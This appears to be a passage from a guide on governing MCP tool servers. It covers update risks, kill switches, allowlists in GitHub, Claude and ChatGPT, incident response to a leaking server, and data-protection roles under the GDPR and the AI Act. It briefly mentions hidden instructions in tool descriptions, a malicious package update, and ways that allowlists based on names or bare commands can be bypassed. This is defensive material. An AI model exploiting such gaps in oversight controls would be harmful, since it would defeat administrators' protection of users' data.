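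Automatic updates can also make a model less reliable. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers, then tested 12 models on the same tasks before and after. Performance fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or changing tools caused most of the harm, while removing unnecessary ones made little difference. So a company that depends on a particular workflow has reason to test new definitions before adopting them, even if it trusts the server's operator.

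The case for freezing as protection against attacks is harder to judge. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers. But it looked for known patterns in public code, so it could have missed disguised instructions or servers that send different descriptions when running. Still, an administrator is much more likely to see a tool broken by an ordinary update than a malicious description.

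A frozen list is worth the inconvenience for tools that send messages, move money or delete data, because one bad change could do serious harm. Automatic updates with checks are probably better for a tool that only searches public documentation. OpenAI could make frozen lists much less inconvenient for workspaces by comparing workspace apps with their live servers every day, as it already does for public plugins, and emailing the administrator when something changes.

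## Who can switch a tool server off

A frozen tool list does not protect data once a server's code has begun to leak it, because tool calls still go to the live server. Someone then needs a kill switch, which is any control that quickly shuts down a tool server or cuts off access to it. There are five common kinds, and different parties control them.

| Kill switch | Who holds it | What it stops | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
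|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | Server operator | All calls to that copy | Seconds | Other copies; tokens |
| Revoking tokens at the service | Service vendor, and often the user or an account administrator | Any program that uses those tokens | Often at once | The process; the user's ability to sign in again |
| Disconnecting in the host application | User | That user's calls from that application | Usually at once | The process; other applications; tokens at the service |
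| An administrator's block | The user's employer | Connections from applications that enforce the block | From moments to about an hour | The process; other applications; tokens |
| Removal from a directory or package registry | Whoever runs the directory, or the publisher | New installations | At once | Installed copies and existing connections |

### Stopping the process

Stopping the server process cuts off every host application that uses it, including any the operator doesn't know about. If the server runs on several machines, the operator has to stop it on all of them.

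On a laptop, killing the server's process may not keep it off, because the host application may treat this as a crash and restart the server. Even if it doesn't, it will normally start the server again the next time it opens. The user therefore has to turn the server off in the application's settings or delete its entry there.

Credentials also survive. When Mittwald switched off its tool server, the session tokens that the attacker had copied still worked.

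### Tokens that outlive a disconnection

Suppose a bookkeeper disconnects her accounting connector in Claude. According to Anthropic's directory FAQ, the company removes the tokens from its own systems, but access and refresh tokens "remain valid until expiration" at the identity provider, the system that issued them. A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without another sign-in, so it usually lasts much longer than an access token.

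Anthropic's setup instructions for custom connectors are less clear. They list disconnecting in Claude and using the service's own security settings as ways to revoke permissions, as if they were equivalent. The FAQ is the better guide, because disconnecting removes the token from Claude but only the provider can cancel it.

A leftover access token is a risk only if someone else has a copy. The tool server received the token with every call, so a server that leaked invoices may have leaked tokens too. If the bookkeeper disconnects at 09:05 and her token lasts an hour, a thief could use it until 10:05 at the latest. If it lasts 30 days, the thief could have up to a month. The tool server may also hold a separate key for the accounting service, which disconnecting in Claude doesn't affect.

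Some services let users cancel access themselves. Kolleno's *Manage and Disconnect MCP Apps* describes a settings page in its accounts-receivable software that lists each connected AI application, when it was last used, when its access expires and which companies it can reach. Clicking "Disconnect" revokes the session immediately.

Revoking a token doesn't stop the user from signing in again. A service that rejects a token should return a 401 error so that Claude treats the session as invalid. The user then has to sign in again to use the connector, and may well do so if they haven't heard about the leak. An administrator should therefore block the connector or warn its users before revoking the tokens.

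In ChatGPT, the power to end access can also be split between two administrators. Some Microsoft apps need organisation-wide permissions from an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. OpenAI treats these permissions and ChatGPT's own settings as separate checks, so a ChatGPT administrator who disables an app should also ask the Entra administrator to revoke its permissions. The "Approved" label in ChatGPT only records the last approval completed there, so the permissions may have been revoked since.

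### GitHub's allowlists

An administrator's block usually takes the form of an allowlist, a denylist or both. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* describes the lists that GitHub introduced in August 2026 for Copilot, its AI assistant. An enterprise owner writes them in a settings file in one of the company's private repositories, and Copilot applications fetch the file from GitHub. A bookkeeping software company might use this one:

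```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.accounts.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/invoices/index.js"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.accounts.example/beta" }
  ]
}
```

The `*` stands for any text. The table shows what happens when developers add various servers to their own settings.

| Server a developer adds | Result | Reason |
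|---|---|---|
| `https://mcp.accounts.example/v2` | Allowed | The address fits the pattern |
| `https://mcp.accounts.example/beta` | Blocked | The denylist overrides the allowlist |
| `node /opt/invoices/index.js` | Allowed | The command is identical |
| `node /opt/invoices/index.js --debug` | Blocked | The command has an extra argument |
| `https://tools.stranger.example/mcp`, named "accounts" | Blocked | The address fits no pattern, and the name doesn't count |

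GitHub converts web addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so a developer can't evade a rule by spelling an address differently. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code checks commands and addresses again after replacing any variables with their values. This prevents a developer from using a variable to hide an unapproved program.

A third kind of rule matches the server's name, but GitHub warns that this is "not a security control". Developers choose the names in their own settings, so anyone could name an unapproved server "github", and it would run if the allowlist contained only name rules. Once the list contains an address rule, every remote server must match an address, and once it contains a command rule, every local server must match a command. The October 2025 preview for three other editors matched servers by name only, according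 to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025).

An exact command is much harder to imitate, but it doesn't identify the code that the command runs. A rule that allowed `npx -y postmark-mcp@latest` would have let in the malicious update as well as the harmless versions. Administrators should approve a pinned version, or a program they have installed in a folder that users can't change.

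GitHub's lists fail closed (they block access) when the configuration is malformed or the application can't verify it. A typing mistake may therefore cut developers off from tools they need, but it shouldn't let an unapproved server through.

An administrator who needs to stop every server quickly can empty the allowlist, but deleting it would remove the restriction. To block one server, she can add it to the denylist, which always takes priority.

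The block doesn't take effect everywhere immediately. According to GitHub (2026), applications apply new settings within about an hour, or as soon as the developer restarts them or signs in again. Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines, reads the new settings when it gets its next task.

Companies can also install the settings directly on laptops, which makes urgent changes harder. In July, GitHub (2026) wrote that settings from device management override those fetched from GitHub. It later specified that, for MCP lists, a server must pass every layer of policy. VS Code has a diagnostic command that shows which policy is in force, and it is wise to test the block on one laptop before relying on it.

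### Applications that don't enforce the list

The lists first applied to VS Code, the Copilot desktop app and Copilot's command-line program. On 18 August, GitHub (2026) added the JetBrains code editors. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* includes Visual Studio, Eclipse and Xcode, but it covers an older method based on a company's own catalogue of servers. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, that method is weaker because it matches only names or identifiers, and users can bypass it by editing their configuration files.

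The list has no effect on an application that doesn't enforce it. GitHub wrote of its managed settings in general that a company's governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface". A developer blocked from a server in VS Code, for example, could connect to the same server from Claude Desktop, unless her employer has restricted that application too.

VS Code has a similar gap because it can also run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as coding agents. Neither can enforce Copilot's MCP lists, so Microsoft disables both by default whenever a company uses any managed settings. Even a setting about usage statistics can have this effect, so an administrator may switch off developers' Claude sessions by accident. Since version 1.147, administrators can allow these sessions again, but they then run without the MCP lists.

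### What Claude and ChatGPT administrators can block

In Claude, an organisation's owner can remove a remote server's custom connector for all members. Claude calls remote connectors from Anthropic's cloud, so the removal shouldn't depend on a new policy reaching each laptop.

The owner must change two settings to switch off all local servers in Claude Desktop. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, turning off "Allow local MCP servers" stops the servers that users have added themselves, but desktop extensions can still start their own unless the owner also chooses "Block all desktop extensions". These controls in the organisation's settings are in beta for the Enterprise plan. They don't apply when an employee uses a personal account, and a policy installed on the computer overrides them even if it is less strict.

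An owner can also use an allowlist to permit only selected extensions. Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* warns that turning it on for the first time deletes every extension already installed, and users have to reinstall the approved ones by hand. The allowlist doesn't protect against someone altering an extension's files after it has been approved.

Claude Code has allowlists and denylists with the same setting names as GitHub's, but the defaults differ. Users can add servers to the allowlist in their own settings unless the administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. A denylist entry always applies, but a rule for `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard port, so it does not block a server on the same machine at port 8443.

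According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks these lists before it loads a server and when a user reconnects one. A server already connected may therefore keep working until the session restarts, so the administrator should ask everyone to restart. Claude Code fetches new settings at startup and every hour. If the first fetch on a new machine fails, Claude Code normally starts without them, but Anthropic offers a setting that prevents this.

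ChatGPT administrators can disable an app for the whole workspace or, on Enterprise and Edu plans, for particular roles. The plugin that contained the app may remain installed, along with any written instructions that don't need the app. If ChatGPT reaches the server through a tunnel, stopping the tunnel client also cuts ChatGPT off.

Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, connects to local and remote servers directly and has its own allowlist. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a server's name and its address or command must both match an entry on the list. The documented rule for a local server lists only the program, not its arguments, so a rule allowing `npx` would probably allow any npm package. If Codex has no valid stored policy and can't fetch one, it continues without the allowlist that OpenAI's cloud would have supplied.

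For some services, both companies can also stop employees from connecting work accounts to a personal Claude or ChatGPT account. In ChatGPT, the block applies only to new connections, so an administrator dealing with a leak still has to find existing ones.

### Removal from a directory or registry

Removing a server from a public directory mainly protects people who haven't installed it yet. Installed copies of postmark-mcp stayed on users' machines after its deletion from npm. Anthropic may remove a connector from its directory for poor performance or reliability, but users could still add the same address as a custom connector.

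A company's own registry can have a stronger effect. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* describes a "Registry only" policy for GitHub Copilot, which limits developers to servers in the company's registry, even for local servers. Removing an entry then effectively blocks the server, with the weaknesses of the older method. But since VS Code 1.145, a managed allowlist takes precedence over the registry, so an administrator who deletes a leaking server from the registry hasn't blocked it if it is still on the allowlist.

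### The first hour after a leak

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 40 employees who use an accounting tool server, most of them through Claude and a few programmers through Copilot. At 09:00 the firm's administrator learns that the server is sending copies of invoices to an unknown address. The times below are illustrative and assume she has the necessary permissions in Claude, GitHub and the accounting service.

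If the accounting company runs the server for all its customers, she has to work from the outside:

- **09:02:** She removes the connector from the firm's Claude organisation, which stops Claude's calls for everyone.
- **09:05:** She revokes the employees' tokens at the accounting service. They can't reconnect through the firm's Claude accounts, because the connector is gone.
- **09:10:** She sends the accounting company her evidence, adds the server's address to GitHub's denylist and asks the programmers to restart their editors. An editor that nobody restarts could keep using the server until about 10:10.

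The firm's part of the leak has probably ended by then, but the server may still be leaking other customers' invoices. Only the accounting company can stop the process, examine its logs and find out who was affected, as Asana had to do with its own server. Anthropic can stop its products from calling the server, but it can't cancel tokens at the accounting service.

If the firm runs the server itself, she can start with the leak:

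- **09:01:** She cuts the server off from the network. This stops the leak, while keeping the process and its logs available for investigation.
- **09:05:** She revokes every credential that passed through the server, since the faulty or malicious code may have copied them.
- **09:15:** She searches the logs for the unknown address and lists the invoices sent there.
- **09:40:** If an earlier version is safe, she installs it with new credentials. Otherwise the server stays off.

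The accounting company can't stop this process, but it can refuse the server's credentials. Anthropic can only stop sending calls to the server. If the firm connects Claude through a tunnel, stopping only the tunnel wouldn't be enough, because the server could keep sending invoices to the unknown address.

If the server is a package on 40 laptops, no single action stops them all:

- **09:02:** She revokes the server's keys at the accounting service, which cuts off every copy, even on laptops at home. If employees created their own keys, she needs a list of them or a control that cancels them all.
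- **09:05:** She asks all employees to quit the applications that use the server, which normally stops it, and to leave them closed until they have removed it.
- **09:10:** She turns off local servers and desktop extensions for Claude Desktop, and removes the package's command from GitHub's allowlist. Adding the command to the denylist would be less reliable, because a copy started with one extra argument would no longer match.
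- **10:10:** Most of the programmers' editors have fetched the new policy, but a laptop that was offline has not.

Each tool server process can still read files on its laptop and send them out until it ends, even without a key for the accounting service. Neither the accounting company nor Anthropic can stop a process on an employee's laptop. The firm could stop one remotely only if it already had software for managing its computers.

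A self-hosted server is the quickest to stop completely, provided someone who can do it is at work. At night, a vendor with staff on duty would probably act sooner than a small firm that hosts its own server. An organisation that runs its own server should therefore give at least two people the access and written instructions to stop it.

### When a vendor withdraws a tool

A service vendor or an AI vendor that can stop a harmful server can also withdraw a useful one. Mittwald's customers could not restore the company's tool server while Mittwald kept it off. A service vendor might also close its server because it costs too much to run, or offer it only on a more expensive plan.

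AI vendors withdraw features too. OpenAI's sync apps kept a search index of a company's documents. According to OpenAI's current guide for administrators, administrator-managed sync is no longer available. Members can still connect Google Drive for live access, but a company that relied on the index had to adapt.

The maker of a host application can also change how it runs tools. Microsoft plans to remove VS Code's "Local" mode for running agents by February 2027. Companies that wrote scripts to enforce their rules in that mode have to convert the scripts and test them in its replacement.

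Connections can also disappear without an announcement. On OpenAI's forum, ferrants reported in *All my custom mcp connectors, not just ones connected via ngrok* that all their custom connectors had disappeared from ChatGPT. The cause is unclear, but a connector can disappear this way while its server is still running normally.

Self-hosting protects an organisation if the service vendor closes its shared server or removes a tool from it. For example, an organisation that runs its own copy of GitHub's public code can keep using and repairing it even if GitHub stops publishing updates.

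But the copy still depends on the service. If GitHub rejects the copy's tokens or changes the programming interface the copy uses, the tools will fail wherever they run. The same would happen if the accounting company closed the firm's account. Only a server that works with the organisation's own data, such as invoice files on its own disk, avoids this dependence.

An AI vendor can stop supporting a connection even if the organisation hosts the server itself. Because MCP is an open standard, the organisation can connect the same server to another company's host application, but it may have to set up sign-in again and test how a different model uses the tools. A firm that needs the tools every day should test a second application in advance and make sure its staff can still do the work directly in the accounting service.

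## Who answers for a server in contract and data protection law

A company may have to answer for a leak from a tool server that it doesn't run and can't shut down. In Europe the main rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, and gives most duties to whoever decides what happens to that data, even if it is on someone else's machine.

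### Controllers and processors

A controller is a person or organisation that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a shop keeps its customers' complaints in another company's help-desk system, the shop is the controller and the help-desk company is normally a processor.

The European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's national regulators, explains how to tell a controller from a processor in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The controller decides why data is processed and the "essential means" of processing it: which data, about whom, for how long, and who may see it. A controller doesn't need access to the data. A processor may choose practical details such as hardware, software and security measures. Running a tool server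 mostly involves such details, so a company can run one and still be only a processor.

Contracts help to identify the roles but can't change them. A company that decides why and how to use the data is a controller, even if its contract says "processor". A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and breaks the law by doing so.

The Board wrote its guidance before MCP existed, and no court or regulator appears to have applied these definitions to a tool server. The roles below are inferences from the Board's examples of cloud storage, payroll and IT support.

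### The roles in each deployment

A service vendor that runs a shared server for business customers is usually their processor. In the Board's cloud storage example, the provider alone writes the contract and the customer can only accept or refuse it, but the customer is still the controller because it chose to use the service.

Some service vendors are controllers, though. In the Board's example, a payroll company is a processor because it follows the employer's instructions, while the bank that pays the salaries is a controller because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep it. The two could run identical tool server code and still have different roles.

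An organisation that runs its own server is normally the controller. Its IT department isn't a processor, because it belongs to the same organisation. But a parent company that runs one server for its subsidiaries is probably a processor for each of them and needs a contract with each. A cloud company that rents out the machines is a processor too. An outside contractor who maintains the server and regularly sees the data is also a processor, but one who fixes a single bug and might see some data by accident is not.

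The publisher of the code is usually neither a controller nor a processor, because it never receives the data. The publisher of postmark-mcp is an exception. He took copies of other people's emails for his own purpose, which seems to make him a controller of those copies.

The AI vendor's role depends on the plan. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) names the business customer as controller and has OpenAI process the data for it. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms applies a similar addendum automatically whenever a customer submits personal data. On personal plans, the AI vendor is usually a controller itself. The vendor's role is less clear when it keeps a business customer's flagged conversations for its own safety checks, and no regulator seems to have decided the question.

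### The exemption for personal use

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who plans a birthday party using a local server that reads her own address book has no duties under it. The regulation still applies to the companies that provide the means of processing the data, such as the AI vendor.

The exemption depends on the activity, so using a personal laptop or a personal ChatGPT account isn't enough to qualify. The business owner who searches her invoices with a local server isn't exempt, because the invoices relate to her business.

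### One support worker and three tool servers

Suppose Ines answers complaints for an online furniture shop in Portugal. The shop keeps its support tickets with a help-desk company. She wants a model to read last week's tickets and list the most common faults. The tickets contain names and addresses, and one describes an injury from a collapsing chair.

The shop is the controller in every version below, because it collected the tickets and decides what to use them for. The help-desk company stores them on the shop's behalf, so the shop also needs a contract with it in every version.

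**The help-desk company's shared server.** The shop has a business plan with an AI vendor and switches on the help-desk company's tool server. It needs a written contract with each company. The GDPR requires each contract to limit the processor to documented instructions and to cover security, help with breaches, deletion of data when the service ends and audits, among other things. The shop probably signed one with the help-desk company years ago, but should check that it covers the tool server. Anthropic asks developers of servers in its directory for a link to their data processing terms, but accepts standard terms that don't mention MCP.

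The AI vendor would answer to the shop for the help-desk company's work if that company were its sub-processor, because a processor that brings in another stays fully liable to the controller for the other's work. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, last updated in December 2025, rule out that relationship by stating that neither OpenAI nor the developer processes personal data on the other's behalf. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026, a customer who enables an app "authorize[s] and instruct[s]" OpenAI to send data to it. On this reading, the shop has told one of its processors to pass data to another, and has to deal with each of them directly. The reading fits the facts reasonably well, but it is OpenAI's own, and no court has tested it.

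Suppose a bug shows the shop's tickets to another customer, as could have happened at Asana. The help-desk company must tell the shop "without undue delay". The shop must then report the breach to its national regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, as it might be for the customer with the injury, the shop must normally tell them too. The European Commission proposed relaxing the 72-hour rule in November 2025, but the rule was still in the official text in July 2026.

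Asana wrote to customers twelve days after finding its bug. For customers covered by the GDPR, which requires notice without undue delay, twelve days looks long, but no regulator has published a decision on the delay.

The shop's IT team now runs its own tool server, which fetches tickets through the help-desk company's ordinary API. The shop still needs its contract with the AI vendor, and one with a cloud company if it rents the machine. It needs no data processing contract with the publisher of the code, but it has little protection if the code is faulty. For example, GitHub publishes its tool server under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties.

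If this server leaks data, no processor will notify the shop, so the IT team has to notice the leak itself. The 72-hour deadline starts when the shop becomes aware of it. A leak between colleagues can also be a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised access. If a warehouse worker's model can read the injury complaint through a shared key, the shop may not have to report it, but it must at least record what happened.

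**A local server installed without permission.** Ines becomes the server operator when she downloads a package, gives it her help-desk key and connects it to her personal account with an AI vendor. Nobody at the shop knows about the server.

The shop is normally still responsible. According to the European Data Protection Board, processing by employees within an organisation's activities "may be presumed to take place under that organisation's control". Ines broke a rule about software, but she was doing the shop's work for its purposes. The GDPR also requires the shop to take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions. A regulator would probably ask whether the shop had trained its staff, offered them an approved tool or blocked unapproved ones.

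If Ines instead uses the tickets for herself, for example to find customers for her own furniture business, she becomes a controller with her own liability. The Board notes that the employer could still have some responsibility if poor security made the misuse possible.

The shop has no contract with the AI vendor for Ines's account, so customers' complaints have gone to an outside company under consumer terms. This may be a reportable breach even if the package is harmless. The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2024 that employees who enter personal data into AI chatbots against their employer's rules can cause a data breach, and said it had received several reports of such breaches. Once the shop finds out, it should cancel the help-desk key, have Ines delete the conversations and the package, and assess the risk to the people in the tickets. Her laptop may hold the best record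 of what the server did.

| | Shared vendor server | Shop's own server | Ines's local server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the process | Help-desk company | Shop | Ines |
| Controller of the tickets | Shop | Shop | Normally the shop |
| Processing contracts the shop needs | Help-desk company, AI vendor | Help-desk company, AI vendor, any cloud company | The same as for an approved server, but it has none with the AI vendor for her account |
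| Probably notices a leak first | Help-desk company | Shop's IT team | Possibly nobody |
| Reports to the regulator | Shop | Shop | Shop |

An approved account only partly solves the problem, because Anthropic lets people sign in to tool servers with personal credentials from inside a company's Claude account. Ines could connect her private note-taking service and have the model save ticket summaries to it, unless the shop restricts which connectors she can use. The shop would then have a contract with the AI vendor but not with the company that holds the notes.

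### What AI vendors require of server developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave data protection to whoever supplies the server. Anthropic tells developers that their servers "must handle compliance independently from Claude". So if one of the shop's customers asks for his data to be erased, the shop has to deal with both the ticket at the help-desk company and any summary in a Claude conversation, because deleting the ticket won't remove the summary.

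Anthropic's current Software Directory Policy, which some older pages call the MCP Directory Policy, requires developers to follow the law, publish a privacy policy and collect only the data their tools need. Developers may not collect unrelated parts of a conversation, even for logs.

Under the accompanying Software Directory Terms, a developer who submits a server also agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the software or to users' interactions with it. The terms make no exception for free software or local servers. A hobbyist who lists a desktop extension may have no role under the GDPR, because he never receives users' data, but still owe Anthropic this indemnity. According to Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ*, the company doesn't normally negotiate these terms.

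OpenAI's developer terms are broader because they also cover custom servers that were never submitted to a public directory. Anyone who creates a custom connector in ChatGPT's developer mode accepts these terms. If the furniture shop connects its own server this way, OpenAI treats the shop as a developer as well as a customer. The shop must then keep the server secure and promptly tell OpenAI, as well as its regulator, about any breach. It must also cover OpenAI against third-party claims arising from the app. OpenAI limits its own total liability under these terms to $100, where the law allows, but gives the developer no matching limit.

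The terms also forbid apps from handling payment card data or health information protected by US law. Customers sometimes type card numbers into support tickets, so the shop would be wise to have its server remove them before returning results.

OpenAI's service terms make a customer who adds a custom app responsible for ensuring that the connected service also follows the developer terms. A company that adds a third party's server by its address could therefore be responsible to OpenAI for a program it can't inspect. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once it reaches an app OpenAI doesn't own.

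In its guide for API customers, OpenAI calls remote MCP servers "third-party services". It uses the same label for custom apps in ChatGPT, including those whose servers the customer runs. The GDPR uses "third party" more narrowly, for anyone other than the person concerned, the controller, the processor and their authorised staff. OpenAI's label therefore covers the shop's own server, even though the shop is not a third party under the GDPR for the data in its own tickets.

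These contracts divide the costs among the companies that accept them, but they don't bind the customer with the injury. He can claim compensation from the shop if its breach of the GDPR harmed him, and from a processor that failed in its own duties. The regulator can also fine either company, regardless of their contracts.

### "Deployer" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. It also uses "operator" as a collective term for deployers, providers and several others, which differs from the two meanings that AI vendors and MCP documents give the word.

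Running a tool server probably doesn't by itself make anyone a deployer. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An ordinary tool server looks up a ticket using fixed rules a programmer wrote, and the model does the inference. The furniture shop is a deployer because its staff use the model for the shop's work, regardless of whether the help-desk company or the shop's own IT team runs the server.

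The answer could change if the server contains a model, for example one that sorts tickets by how angry the customer sounds. The server may then be an AI system, or part of one. Whoever uses it for their own work could be its deployer, and the company that developed it and offers it under its own name could be its provider, which has heavier duties. Courts and regulators do not appear to have ruled on when a tool server counts as an AI system or part of one. They also have not settled whether an employer is the deployer when someone like Ines uses an AI product against its rules, since that use may not be "under its authority".

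Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Compiling a list of common furniture faults is unlikely to involve one, but software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk. If a tool server supplies applicants' files to such software, the Act may require the server's supplier to agree in writing with the software's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty. A service vendor could therefore have the duty for the shared server it runs, but not for the same code published under such a licence for others to run.
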